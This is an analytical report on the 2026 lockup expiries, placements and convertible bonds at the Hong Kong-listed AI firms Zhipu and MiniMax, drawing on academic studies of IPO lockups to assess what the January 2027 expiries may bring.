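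MiniMax had a separate problem with its M3 model, which it released on 1 June to a mixed reception, with developers arguing about the pricing. The stock fell more than 15% that day, according to 刘, which was over a quarter of its two-week loss. *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (Caixin, 2026) also cites a broker's note about investors switching into very large new listings, and SpaceX went public on 12 June. The wider market was weak, but the Hang Seng Tech Index's 8.4% fall in a month was far too small to explain a halving.

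Both stocks dropped again on 2 July, a week before the expiries. That day 李隽 quoted 伍礼贤, a strategist at Everbright Securities, who expected some selling pressure once the lockups ended but also saw money leaving AI stocks as Tencent and Alibaba recovered. By the close on 7 July, Zhipu had fallen to HK$1,610, 46% below its peak.

### Zhipu on 8 July

From that morning, Zhipu's cornerstone investors could sell 25.68 million shares, worth about HK$41.3 billion at the previous close, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). The stock opened about 3% lower and at one point was down nearly 10%. It then recovered, reached HK$1,918 and closed at HK$1,825.

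Holders of nearly 70% of those shares had said they would keep them. They included JSC International Investment Fund, WT Asset Management and Optimas Capital, according to 鲍. If they all kept their word, at most about 7.7 million shares could have reached the market, less than half of Zhipu's free float of about 17.4 million at the time.

Some holders may well have sold during the early fall, despite the later rise, and found plenty of buyers. JPMorgan had just raised its target price from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000, and short sellers may have bought shares back when the drop they had bet on didn't come. At the previous close, the cornerstone investors' shares were worth about 14 times what they had paid, but whatever they sold that day wasn't enough to keep the price down.

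### MiniMax on 9 July

MiniMax shares also started calmly, opening slightly down at HK$359.80 and then rising as much as 9.6%. They later fell nearly 22% to a low of HK$283.80 and closed at HK$297.40, according to 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported turnover of HK$6.84 billion. Based on the day's highest price, at least 17.2 million shares changed hands, slightly more than MiniMax's entire float of 17.07 million the day before.

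MiniMax's investors had made even stronger promises than Zhipu's. More than 80% of its pre-IPO and cornerstone holders intended to keep their shares, including the investment firms Boyu, Aspex and Janchor and state-owned investors such as China Life's investment arm, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax解禁前夕 超八成Pre IPO及基石股东表态长期持有*. MiniMax itself supplied the information.

The promises not to sell are compatible with the fall in MiniMax's share price. By the most quoted count, the July release was 146 million shares, or about 162 million with the cornerstone shares. If "more than 80%" refers to shares, holders who had made no promise could still have owned around 30 million, nearly twice the old float. If it refers to the number of investors, the figure could be higher or lower. Promises covered a smaller percentage at Zhipu, but the holders there who had made none owned less than half of Zhipu's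 old float.

Broker data gives some idea of who sold. 证券时报 listed the five brokers whose clients, taken together, sold the most MiniMax stock on 9 July after subtracting what they bought:

| Broker | Net sales (million shares) |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 2.52 |
| CLSA | 0.53 |
| CICC Hong Kong | 0.47 |
| Haitong International | 0.32 |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **4.09** |

XEP-1 Holdings and either Nexus Vector or Charoen Pokphand Robot were among the early investors who had deposited shares with Morgan Stanley before the expiry. Others had used firms including Haitong, UBS and HSBC. 袁梅, research director at the data company 沙利文捷利, concluded that most of the sellers were cornerstone or pre-IPO investors.

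That reading is reasonable, and the deposits at Morgan Stanley support it, although broker totals don't show who sold. 证券时报 also took the jump in trading volume as a sign that holders whose lockups had ended were selling. This is weaker evidence, because short-term traders can produce a lot of volume by trading the same shares back and forth.

The five brokers' net sales came to only about 2.5% of the 162 million shares and were worth at most HK$1.6 billion, yet MiniMax's market value fell by about HK$20 billion that day. Many holders may have sold through other brokers, buyers may have lowered their offers because they expected more shares to follow, or both. The second possibility matters for January because it would mean the price can fall a long way before most of the released shares are sold.

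The stock fell another 9.68% on 10 July and 17.13% on Monday, 13 July, when it closed below its opening price on its first day of trading. Yan Junjie's letter to staff, which investors had the weekend to consider, did not visibly help the price. In it he pledged shares and, 金融界 reported, promised to take no pay until MiniMax achieves artificial general intelligence.

### The new shares and MiniMax's bonds

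Zhipu announced its placement before trading on 9 July, less than a day after its best session of the week. MiniMax announced its own on the morning of 10 July, together with the bonds. The two companies asked investors for HK$47.5 billion in two days, more than the value of all the Zhipu shares just released from lockup.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 19.78 million | 35.6 million |
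| Price | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Discount to the last close | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Part of the enlarged company | 4.25% | 10.19% |
| New shares as a multiple of the float before July | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Raised from shares | HK$31.4 billion | HK$9.5 billion |
| Raised from convertible bonds | None | HK$6.5 billion |

Zhipu's discount was smaller, at 6.7%, when measured against the average close of the previous five days. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026) gives both figures and explains why Zhipu needed money. By 30 June, the company had used over 93% of what it raised in January. The placement raised more than six times that sum. Zhipu assigned 55% of the proceeds to research and computing, 15% to expansion and acquisitions, and 30% to working capital and general purposes, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *COMPLETION OF PLACING OF NEW H SHARES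 UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026).

Zhipu's stock first rose after the placement, although a large sale at a 13% discount would normally pull the price down. It reached HK$2,222 that day, according to 东方财富网's *下半年新模型竞赛启动前，智谱授权配售新H股募资* (2026), before slipping to HK$1,888 in the afternoon. The next day it fell 19.29% to HK$1,640, which implies that it had recovered to close at about HK$2,032 on the first day. At that close, investors who had agreed to buy at HK$1,588 had a gain of 28%. The fall erased most of that gain. Some of these investors may have contributed to it by selling to lock in their profit, but there is no broker data to confirm this.

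MiniMax said it had spent faster than planned on computing infrastructure. It intended to spend 80% of the new money on infrastructure and model research, as Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reported. More than a hundred institutions took part and ordered seven times the amount on offer, according to 金融界, and several pre-IPO and cornerstone investors bought more.

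Despite those orders, MiniMax's shares were trading below the placing price within days. The buyers had committed on 10 July to pay HK$268 a share. MiniMax's *COMPLETION OF PLACING OF 35,600,000 NEW CLASS A SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* dates the completion to 14 July, and by then the stock had closed at HK$222.60, 17% below what they paid.

The bonds work as follows. A MiniMax subsidiary borrowed HK$6.5 billion until July 2027, and MiniMax guaranteed the debt. The bonds pay no interest. At maturity, an investor gets back HK$102.75 for every HK$100 lent or, by converting at HK$335 a share, takes stock instead. The conversion price was 25% above the placement price and 12.6% above the last close. An investor who waits until maturity does better by converting only if the share price is above about HK$344. If nobody converts, MiniMax owes HK$6.68 billion in July 2027. (The Standard also mentioned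 a coupon of 2.75% a year, but MiniMax's filing calls them zero-coupon bonds. The 2.75% is probably the extra payment at maturity.)

A convertible bond sale can also add to selling of the shares that day. Some buyers, especially hedge funds, want the option to convert but not the risk that the share price falls, so they short the stock as a hedge. If bondholders had hedged half of the 19.4 million shares they could receive, they would have sold 9.7 million shares, more than twice the five brokers' net sales on 9 July. How much hedging took place isn't public.

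### The fall of 17 July

Zhipu's largest fall came nine days after its lockup expired. The stock dropped from HK$1,548 to HK$1,107 in one session, erasing about HK$205 billion of market value and leaving the placement buyers with a 30% loss, according to 孙 (2026) in *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿*. More than HK$10.8 billion of the stock had traded by just after 1 pm, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱跌幅扩大至25%，成交额超108亿港元* (2026).

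The lockup is a poor explanation for that day. On 16 July Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. In *China's Moonshot AI launched its largest model ever*, Tolomia (2026) reported that shares in rival AI companies plunged. In *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, Gordon (2026) compared the reaction to the one in January 2025, when a cheap and capable Chinese model hit technology stocks around the world. Chip and memory stocks also fell in Hong Kong and on the mainland. The cornerstone investors could also sell, and the larger float may have made selling easier for everyone, but the news would have hurt Zhipu even without the expiry.

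Zhipu's shares kept falling after July. In September, the company placed more new shares at HK$714 each, 35% below the closing price on 17 July. Part of that gap is the usual discount on placements. None of Zhipu's lockups ended between those dates.

### Why Zhipu rose and MiniMax fell

The most obvious difference is the size of the release. Zhipu's added about 1.5 shares for every share already trading, while MiniMax's added 8.5 to 9.5. The two releases were much closer in value, at about HK$41 billion for Zhipu and HK$53 billion to HK$59 billion for MiniMax.

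In the week of the expiries, The Standard reported that 16.5 million MiniMax shares worth HK$5.7 billion would be released, against HK$46 billion at Zhipu. This count was too low because it included only the cornerstone investors' shares. Anyone who relied on it would have expected MiniMax to have the easier week, and may have been unpleasantly surprised on the 9th. However, the press had published larger counts since early June, so professional investors should have known about them.

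The two companies' shareholders also differed. 刘 cited analysis by the investment bank CICC and others that financial investors, who are under pressure to cash out, owned much of the MiniMax stock released. The largest holder of released Zhipu shares was a cornerstone investor with state backing. This difference fits the outcome, but the size of investors' gains fits it less well. Zhipu's cornerstone investors had made 14 times their money, and MiniMax's only 2.2 times. If profit alone drove selling, Zhipu's should have been quicker to sell, although MiniMax's earlier investors had presumably paid much less than its cornerstone investors.

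袁梅 stressed the role of mainland buyers. Zhipu had been in Stock Connect for a month, but MiniMax was not yet eligible, so she described MiniMax as being in a "liquidity vacuum" just when it needed buyers. This difference probably helped Zhipu on 8 July. But Zhipu had the same access when it fell 19% on 10 July and 28% on 17 July, so mainland investors can add demand without preventing large falls.

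Opinions of the two companies' models had also diverged. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had impressed analysts, while the response to MiniMax's M3 had been weak. Partly for that reason, Citi cut its target price for MiniMax to HK$533 on 6 July, which was still 47% above the market price. Goldman Sachs was more hopeful and noted that MiniMax's managers still expected annualized revenue of US$1 billion by the end of 2026. Investors had known about M3 for more than five weeks, so its reception better explains why MiniMax was worth so much less than Zhipu by July than why MiniMax's stock fell 18% on a single Thursday.

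The new share sales can't directly explain either company's first-day share price move, since each company announced its sale the following morning. But investors may have expected them. Bloomberg had reported that Zhipu was considering a sale worth billions of US dollars, and Chan wrote on 7 July that some companies were looking at placements. Zhipu then announced its sale before trading on 9 July, the day MiniMax's lockup expired. A MiniMax shareholder who read the announcement could easily have guessed that MiniMax would be next. From 10 July, the effects of the lockup expiry and the share sales can't be separated, and *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (Liu, 2026) attributed the continued fall to both.

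### Why two cases can't settle it

Zhipu had a smaller release of shares than MiniMax, more patient holders, mainland buyers and a better-received model. Any one of these could explain the whole difference between the two stocks' first days after the lockups ended, or each could explain part of it. Their effects can't be separated using the July expiries, because all four factors favored Zhipu. That would require a mixed case, such as a very large release of shares at a company that mainland investors can buy.

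It is also hard to say how much there was to explain, because both stocks had made similarly large moves in the preceding weeks. A fall of 18% would be extraordinary for most companies, but MiniMax also fell more than 15% on 1 June and almost 15% on 2 July. It fell 17% on 23 June, when South Korea's main share index lost 10%, according to a market report on the 证券时报 site. None of its lockups ended on those three days. Zhipu's rise of 13% was no more unusual, because the stock had fallen by more than that six days earlier.

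Three large falls in a row are harder to explain as ordinary volatility. Most likely, the expiry did hurt MiniMax's share price, early investors did some of the selling, and the share sale deepened the decline from the second day. How much each contributed is unknown.

### What applies to January

Nearly all the holders whose Zhipu shares unlock in January invested before the listing, so they look more like the holders whose MiniMax shares unlocked in July than like Zhipu's July group. Zhipu's January release is also larger relative to the float than its July release, though much smaller than MiniMax's July release. Zhipu's 13% rise in July is therefore weak evidence that the stock will do well in January.

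Unlike MiniMax in July, Zhipu can count on at least some mainland buyers. Its January expiry will be a big release of early investors' shares in a stock that mainland investors can buy, which neither company had in July. Zhipu's float has also grown since July, so a sale of a million shares should move the price less than it would have then.

What venture funds did in July is not much of a guide to MiniMax's January release, which depends mainly on what the company's founder does with his shares. The January release is also far smaller relative to the float than July's was.

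The companies' own fundraising added to the pressure on their shares in July, partly because of a coincidence of dates. The exchange's six-month ban on new share issues ended in the same week as the lockups, so both companies could issue shares just as their investors could start selling. Both had spent most of the money from their January listings and immediately sought more. No such ban ends in January 2027, and each company has raised far more since July than it did at its listing.

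Both companies could still sell shares around that time. Zhipu promised its placing agent not to issue more shares for 60 days after the July deal closed, until 11 September, and it returned to the market that month. In its August circular, MiniMax asked shareholders to renew the board's authority to issue new shares. July's placement and bonds had largely used up the existing authority, if it covered the usual 20% of the company. MiniMax's share count grew by only about 3.3 million between the July placement and the end of October, so it had not made another placement of that size. But the bonds due in July 2027 give it a reason to raise money again.

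Holders may also promise to keep their shares, as they did in July. The number of uncommitted shares relative to the float is more useful than the percentage of holders who promise. If holders of 70% of Zhipu's 178.3 million released shares promised to keep them, the other 53.5 million would equal about 63% of the shares that trade now. In July, the same percentage left uncommitted shares equal to 44% of the float at the time.

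## What earlier lockup expiries and research lead one to expect

When lockups ended at American companies in the 1990s, the average stock fell by 1% to 2% relative to the market within a few days. Internet stocks fell by 4% to 7%. About four stocks in ten didn't fall.

Zhipu has more in common with those internet stocks than with the average company, which is some reason to expect its shares to fall several percent around 8 January 2027. A fall of that size would be hard to notice in a stock that rose 15% in one December morning. The research gives less reason to expect a fall at MiniMax, where the holders certain to come out of lockup are executives rather than venture funds.

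### Why the price shouldn't fall on the day, and why it does

Investors can read the date of a lockup expiry in the prospectus. If they expected a stock to drop from HK$100 to HK$95 on 8 January, holders would want to sell on the 7th, and others would sell on the 6th to get ahead of them. By this reasoning, the price should adjust long before the expiry, in principle on the first day of trading, and should change little on the day itself.

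In *The IPO Lock-Up Period* (2000), Ofek and Richardson studied lockup expiries at 1,053 US companies that went public between 1996 and 1998. On average, the stocks returned 1.15 percentage points less than an index of recent listings over the two days around the expiry, and 2.03 points less over five days. Prices did not recover in the following month, and trading volume stayed about 38% higher than before the expiry.

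In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, Field and Hanka (2001) found much the same in 1,948 lockups that expired between 1988 and 1997, with an abnormal return of −1.5% over three days and a permanent 40% rise in trading volume. The effect was therefore not limited to the late 1990s.

Investors may underestimate how much the early holders will sell. Ofek and Richardson doubted this because investors should have learned from such a mistake, yet the two-day fall was nearly the same in each year of their sample, at 1.31%, 1.03% and 1.16%.

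Demand for a stock may also be limited. Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, cites a good deal of evidence against the textbook assumption that investors will buy almost any amount of a stock at its fair price because other stocks are good substitutes. Stocks gain about 3% when they join the S&P 500, although joining reveals nothing about a company's prospects. In a set of 32 buybacks, companies had to pay about 9% more to acquire 15% of their own stock. If removing 15% of the shares can move a price that much, adding several times the free float could plausibly move it too.

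Limited demand explains why a stock is worth less after its lockup expires, but not why the price doesn't fall sooner. The cost of betting on a fall helps explain the delay. Ofek and Richardson found that the gap between buying and selling quotes averaged 3.3% of the share price, more than the average fall, though traders often pay less than the full gap. Stocks fell further where this gap was wide and where short sellers had already borrowed many of the available shares. Ordinary owners could have sold before the expiry and bought back later, but many would have lost the lower US tax rate on gains from shares held long-term. Hong Kong generally doesn't tax such gains, so its investors have one less reason to hold their shares through the expiry.

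Costly shorting and limited demand together explain much of the pattern, but perhaps not all of it. Field and Hanka tested several hypotheses and found no complete explanation.

### Which holders sell

Prices fell much further and trading volume rose much more at companies with venture capital backing. Field and Hanka found that venture funds sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders. This is bad news for Zhipu, because outside investors, many of them venture funds, own 94% of the listed shares that come out of lockup. It is better news for MiniMax, because the low count of its shares coming out of lockup consists entirely of directors' shares.

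In *The Role of Lockups in Initial Public Offerings*, Brav and Gompers (2003) studied 2,794 US offerings and found that insiders accepted longer lockups at companies where outside investors had more reason to fear being exploited. This suggests that a lockup works mainly as a commitment to those investors. They also found that insiders were more likely to be released early if the stock had done well, if venture funds had backed the company or if a prestigious bank had underwritten the offering.

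Early releases make US evidence harder to apply to Zhipu. US stocks often start to slip before the official expiry, probably in part because underwriters let some insiders sell early. Zhipu's early investors can't do this, because their lockup is set by statute and no bank can waive it. If Zhipu's shares fall in late December, the sellers will be people who already own tradable stock, or short sellers.

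Short sellers seem to prepare for expiries. Mayer Brown's *IPO Lockups and Stock Price Declines* describes a study by Green in which venture-backed stocks fell substantially just before their lockups ended. Short selling jumped at the same time and then dropped below its earlier level. The short sellers were apparently poor at predicting which of these stocks would keep falling afterwards.

### The internet stocks of 1998 to 2000

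The closest historical parallel to Zhipu and MiniMax is the dot-com boom, when young companies with large losses and small floats reached very high valuations. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Ofek and Richardson studied 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. Schultz later did a similar study of 447.

| Study | Stocks | Days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
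| Field and Hanka | 1,948 lockups, 1988–1997 | 3 | −1.5% |
| Ofek and Richardson | 1,053 companies of all kinds | 5, ending on the expiry | −2.0% |
| Ofek and Richardson | 305 internet companies | 5, ending on the expiry | −4.1% |
| Schultz | 447 internet companies | 6, ending on the expiry | −5.9% or −6.9%, depending on the index |

The internet stocks also lost another 3.3% in the ten trading days after the expiry, probably because of gradual selling. Earlier studies of ordinary companies had not found such a drift. About four insiders per company sold a combined US$7.6 million of stock in the month that began with the expiry, and three months later about four were still selling a combined US$8.0 million a month. These figures leave out most venture funds, which tend to hand the shares to their own investors, who can sell without reporting it. Zhipu's price on 8 January will therefore be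 weak evidence of how much its early investors eventually sell.

*DotCom Mania* is best known for a much larger number, a fall of as much as 33% over six months. Most of that comes from adding up a drop in daily outperformance over half a year. Before the market crashed in March 2000, the stocks in the sample beat the internet index by 0.23% a day in the six months before their lockups ended, and by 0.01% a day in the six months after. So the typical stock stopped outperforming other internet stocks when its lockup ended, but it didn't lose a third of its value against them.

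Ofek and Richardson went further and argued that newly sellable shares, worth almost US$300 billion by the summer of 2000, helped burst the internet bubble. Schultz found strong evidence against this. Internet stocks lost 58% between 10 March and 17 April 2000, and those still under lockup, whose supply of sellable shares had not changed, did worse than those whose lockups had expired. The number and value of lockups expiring on a given day also had almost no effect on the sector's return that day.

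An expiry can therefore push down one stock without explaining a crash in a whole sector. Zhang reported in *How to ride out Hong Kong’s US$274 billion lock-up expiry wave* that shares worth that amount would come out of lockup in Hong Kong over twelve months. Schultz's result makes that total less alarming because, if American experience is any guide, the price declines should show up mainly in the individual stocks.

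### How a small float can inflate a price

In *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006), Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong modeled why a stock with few tradable shares can become overpriced, and why its price then falls as lockups end. Their model requires that investors disagree about what the stock is worth and that those who think it overpriced are unable to short it.

Suppose optimists think a share is worth HK$100 and pessimists think it is worth HK$60. Both groups dislike risk, so they buy more only at a lower price. Each group will hold one million shares for every HK$1 that the price is below its valuation.

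When the float is 10 million shares, the optimists buy all of them at HK$90. The pessimists would like to sell at that price, but they own no shares and can't borrow any, so their opinion doesn't affect the price. If they could short freely, the price would be HK$75. The other rows of the table follow from the same rule.

| Float (million shares) | Price without shorting | Price with free shorting | Overpricing |
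|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | HK$90 | HK$75 | HK$15 |
| 20 | HK$80 | HK$70 | HK$10 |
| 40 | HK$60 | HK$60 | None |
| 70 | HK$45 | HK$45 | None |

The company is the same in every row. The first 30 million extra shares lower the price by HK$30 because only the optimists are buying. The next 30 million lower it by only HK$15 because the price is now low enough for the pessimists to buy too.

The full model adds a second reason for overpricing. Opinions change over time, so an investor may pay more than he thinks a share is worth if he expects to sell it later to someone more optimistic. This resale option, as Hong and colleagues call it, loses value as the float grows, because one group would have to become even more optimistic to buy all the shares.

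The model also offers an explanation for why prices fall on a date known in advance. Optimistic investors assume that the company's insiders are smart and share their view, so they expect them to keep most of their shares. The insiders are in fact less optimistic and sell more than expected, which lowers the price. Under one set of assumptions, this happens between 50% and 75% of the time, consistent with the roughly 60% of stocks that fall in practice.

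Ofek and Richardson objected that investors should learn from repeated surprises. The model assumes they don't, which is plausible because each new listing attracts its own believers, who may not be the people who were wrong about the last one.

Hong and colleagues then tried numbers meant to resemble the internet bubble. When the float quadrupled, the price fell by 22% if disagreement was the only cause of the overpricing, and by 74% to 79% if the resale option caused at least a quarter of it. The calculation assumes that 80% of the price is bubble, so a 79% fall only means that nearly all of the assumed bubble has disappeared, and these figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

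### Expiries in Hong Kong

A cruder average for Hong Kong circulated around the July expiries. 钛媒体 reported that technology stocks fell by about 4% on average in the three months after lockups ended between 2022 and 2025, and by about 7% in six months. Stocks that had risen a lot since listing tended to fall more. 钛媒体 didn't name the original source, say how many companies the average covered or explain whether it subtracted the movement of the market, so the 4% fall could be an effect of lockups ending or of a general decline in technology stocks.

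SenseTime is the worrying precedent. The Chinese image-recognition company sold less than 5% of its shares in its IPO and listed on 30 December 2021 at HK$3.85 a share. The lockups on its pre-IPO and cornerstone investors expired together six months later. On 30 June 2022 the stock fell 47%, from HK$5.88 to HK$3.13, well below the issue price.

SenseTime's expiry was its first, at a time when hardly any of its shares traded and early investors had waited half a year to sell. It therefore resembles MiniMax's situation in July 2026 more than either company's in January 2027. MiniMax's shares fell 18% on the first day, much less than SenseTime's. SenseTime's fall shows that a stock can do far worse than any average, but the conditions that produced it have partly gone.

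Dobot, a mainland robot maker, is a closer match for Zhipu. Its shares fell by as much as 16.3% on the first anniversary of its listing, when pre-IPO investors could sell for the first time, according to The Standard's *Lock up expiries drag down shares of listed Hong Kong companies*. Zhipu's January expiry is the same kind of event. But 16.3% was the day's low, not the closing fall. On the same day, shares in the drug developer TransThera fell about 17% and those in the parts maker Sanhua fell more than 6% because their cornerstone lockups ended. The article is about stocks that fell, so it would have left out companies whose shares didn't move that day.

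Other stocks have recovered quickly. GMT8 Press' *The Sword Over Hong Kong Stocks* reports that the battery maker CATL and the drug company Hengrui fell in the week before their cornerstone lockups ended in November, then steadied and rebounded. Both already had shares trading on the mainland, so investors could compare the Hong Kong price with a second one, which they can't do for Zhipu and MiniMax.

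If cornerstone investors in the chip designer Biren had a standard six-month lockup, it ended in time for them to sell on 2 July. That day the news about Meta's spare computing power pulled down AI stocks, including Zhipu and MiniMax, which had no lockups ending. Biren's raw price change on 2 July is therefore almost useless as evidence about lockups. One would first have to subtract the fall in comparable stocks, as the American studies do, and even that could mislead, because the news may have affected chip designers and model developers differently.

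### Two unusual stocks, and a second expiry

The US averages were a poor guide to July because the floats of early 2026 were so small. Companies in the US samples had typically sold 15% to 20% of their shares at listing, and the end of the lockup often released three or four times as many. MiniMax entered July with a float of about 5% and faced a release more than eight times as large.

The January expiry is less extreme. Zhipu's float is now 17% of the company, which is ordinary by American standards, and the release is 2.1 times the float, somewhat less than was common in the US. MiniMax's release, by the low count, is only about a third of its float. Based on size alone, the averages fit Zhipu in January quite well and probably overstate the effect at MiniMax.

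Several other features point to a larger fall at Zhipu than the 1% to 2% in the general samples. Venture funds own many of the shares. The stock is also very volatile, and Ofek and Richardson found that volatile stocks fell by about one percentage point more than less volatile ones. Zhipu still trades at about three times its issue price, so it counts as a big riser in 钛媒体's terms, while MiniMax was trading below its issue price in early December. Shorting Zhipu was very expensive in May, although it should be easier now that more shares trade. The internet stocks are the better comparison, and a fall of 4% to 7% like theirs would take HK$14 to HK$24 off a Zhipu share priced at HK$344.

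It is harder to judge whether a second expiry should lower the price less than a first. In the model, extra shares lower the price most when a few optimists set it. Zhipu's float has already grown about fivefold since June, and the price has fallen by 88%. Some pessimists are presumably now willing to buy at a tenth of the peak price, or at least no longer see a reason to short.

*DotCom Mania* contains a little evidence that points the same way. After the March 2000 crash, internet stocks no longer did worse in the six months after their lockups ended than in the six months before. Ofek and Richardson suggested that the crash had already driven out the optimists or changed their minds. The same could be true of Zhipu, although Ofek and Richardson reported the change only for the six-month comparison and not for the days around the expiry.

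The earlier evidence is a limited guide to January. Zhipu's float has grown by about 67 million shares since June, and January will add 178 million in a day, so each share may matter less, but there will be many more of them. The sellers will also be different. The first expiry released only Zhipu's cornerstone investors, so it didn't show how its early investors would behave.

The averages are also harder to apply to MiniMax because of timing. If the directors can't deal in the shares until after the annual results, a study of the days around 11 January would miss any sales they make. Any fall in those days would have to come from the expectation of later sales, or from sales by miHoYo, IDG and the staff platform, if their shares are in fact still locked.

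Even if the averages apply perfectly, one stock's price move can't confirm them. The internet stocks in *DotCom Mania* typically moved 7.4% a day, measured by the standard deviation. Over five days that comes to about 17%, four times the average fall of 4.1%. If returns were normally distributed, such a stock would still have about a 40% chance of rising in the week its lockup ended. A rise in Zhipu's shares that week would therefore not be surprising, even if the expiry itself were certain to lower their price by 4%.

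## How October 2026 commentary and prices treated the January expiry

The January expiry was public knowledge months before October 2026, but commentators that month said little about it when explaining why Zhipu and MiniMax shares were falling. They mostly blamed a price war, disappointing models and a weak market. Zhipu's price probably included some discount for the shares coming out of lockup, but there is no good evidence that it included the full discount.

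Zhipu's shares fell 28% between 9 and 22 October, dropping below HK$500 on the 20th, as 东方财富网's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026) reported. On 22 October MiniMax fell below its issue price of HK$165 for the first time. Both stocks then fell much further before recovering some of their losses.

| Date | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 641.50 | – |
| 20 October | Below 500 during trading | – |
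| 22 October | 460.80 | 160.70 |
| 20 November, morning | 323.60 | – |
| 23 November, morning | – | 97.40 |
| 4 December | – | About 136 |
| 7 December | About 344 | – |
| 8 December, morning | 395.20 | – |

### The US$150 billion loss

One figure quoted in October for the two companies' combined loss from their highs was US$150 billion. That is about right measured from closing highs, but too low measured from the highest prices reached during trading.

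The calculation needs different share counts for the peaks and for October because both companies issued shares in between. Zhipu had 445.8 million shares at its June peak and 487.6 million in October. MiniMax had about 313.6 million at its March peak and 352.5 million in October. At the closing prices of 22 October, Zhipu was worth HK$225 billion and MiniMax HK$57 billion. The table subtracts their combined value from three versions of the peak, converting at HK$7.80 to the US dollar.

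| Peak used | Loss by 22 October (HK$ billion) | Loss (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's highest price during trading | 1,464 | 188 |
| Both on 22 June: Zhipu's intraday high, MiniMax's close | 1,241 | 159 |
| Zhipu at HK$1 trillion, MiniMax at its intraday high | 1,136 | 146 |

The last row uses the round value that 虎嗅 gave for Zhipu on 23 June, the day after its peak. To get exactly US$150 billion with MiniMax at its intraday high, Zhipu's high would have to be about HK$2,320 a share. That is a believable closing price for a stock that had risen as much as 42% in one day, to HK$2,980.

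The choice of October date matters much less. Zhipu was worth HK$88 billion more on 9 October than on 22 October, which changes the total by only US$11 billion. The new shares hardly matter either, as they were worth about US$3 billion by then.

Few people could have sold at the peaks, when only about one share in twenty could trade. Measured from Zhipu's intraday high, about HK$449 billion of the loss was on the 178.3 million H shares whose owners had never been free to sell.

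### Who mentioned the lockups

The press had reported the January date since HSBC's estimate in May. In June, TMTPost's English-language article *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* repeated the 40% figure for Zhipu. By July, articles about the first expiry routinely mentioned the January date.

| Date | Source | What it reported about the coming expiry |
|---|---|---|
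| May | HSBC | 40% of Zhipu sellable from January; MiniMax's executives also locked until then |
| June | TMTPost | Up to 40% of Zhipu in January |
| 2 July | 李隽 | About 40% of Zhipu, starting in January |
| 8 July | 吕 and 刘 | Zhipu's founders, staff and early venture investors locked until 8 January |
| 22 October | 东方财富网 | Heavy lockup pressure on both companies, with no date or number |

The three mentions of 40% probably all come from HSBC, so they shouldn't count as three independent estimates. They also show that investors who relied on the press knew about the listed half of Zhipu's older shares but may not have known about the unlisted half.

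东方财富网's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026), published in October on the evening MiniMax closed below its issue price, is mainly about the price war. Near the end, it cites lockup pressure and hesitation among mainland buyers as reasons Zhipu and MiniMax shares might struggle in the short term.

Other coverage that day explained MiniMax's fall below its IPO price without citing the January expiry. 凤凰AI研究院's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) attributed the fall to competition, high costs and slow commercial progress, and didn't mention lockups. 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026) led with MiniMax's long wait for a strong new model and the worldwide fall in technology stocks.

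证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) didn't give the January expiry as a reason for MiniMax's fall, even though it cited lockups for other companies. It attributed MiniMax's fall to heavy spending and distant profits. It also named several recent listings that fell more than 10% on 22 October, including the sensor maker Hesai, and attributed their falls partly to cornerstone lockups ending.

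Even the mention in 东方财富网 may not refer only to January, because 虎嗅 had expected a second release of MiniMax shares in October. If that release took place, some of the pressure on MiniMax came from shares that could already be sold.

### What else was pushing the shares down

The prices developers pay to use AI models, charged per token (a small piece of text), fell sharply between August and October. On 26 August, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of its main model, and at a twentieth during an introductory offer. OpenAI permanently halved its prices on 23 September. On 19 October, MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash, which it said would cut the total cost of agent tasks by 70%. 东方财富网 listed all three moves and argued that lower revenue per token was making investors look harder at when the companies would earn money.

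This was a change in the business since the summer. In June, 虎嗅 pointed out that use of Zhipu's cloud models had grown by 400% after the company raised prices by 83%. According to 刘, Goldman Sachs argued on 3 July that the price war was reaching a turning point because the Chinese developer DeepSeek was raising its peak-hour prices. Anyone who bought on that view had a good reason to sell by October, regardless of the January expiry.

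New model releases also pushed the shares down. 凤凰AI研究院 reported that M3.1 Flash failed to impress investors and made the selling worse. IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that both stocks dropped sharply again in late October after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters. Zhipu's shares had also dropped sharply in July after Moonshot released its previous model.

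The wider market was also falling on 22 October, with the Hang Seng Tech Index down 3.65% that morning, according to 金融界's *MiniMax跌破发行价，跌幅一度达7.33%* (2026). MiniMax closed down 6.5% that day and Zhipu 7.1%. The market could explain all of that day's fall in the two stocks if they usually move about twice as much as the index, which would be unsurprising for young companies with large losses.

Commentators discussing the sell-off also mentioned a 40% fall in the STAR50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's STAR Market. Two Hong Kong lockups can't have caused that fall, but it could easily have hurt Zhipu, because mainland investors who lose money in Shanghai have less to spend on Hong Kong stocks.

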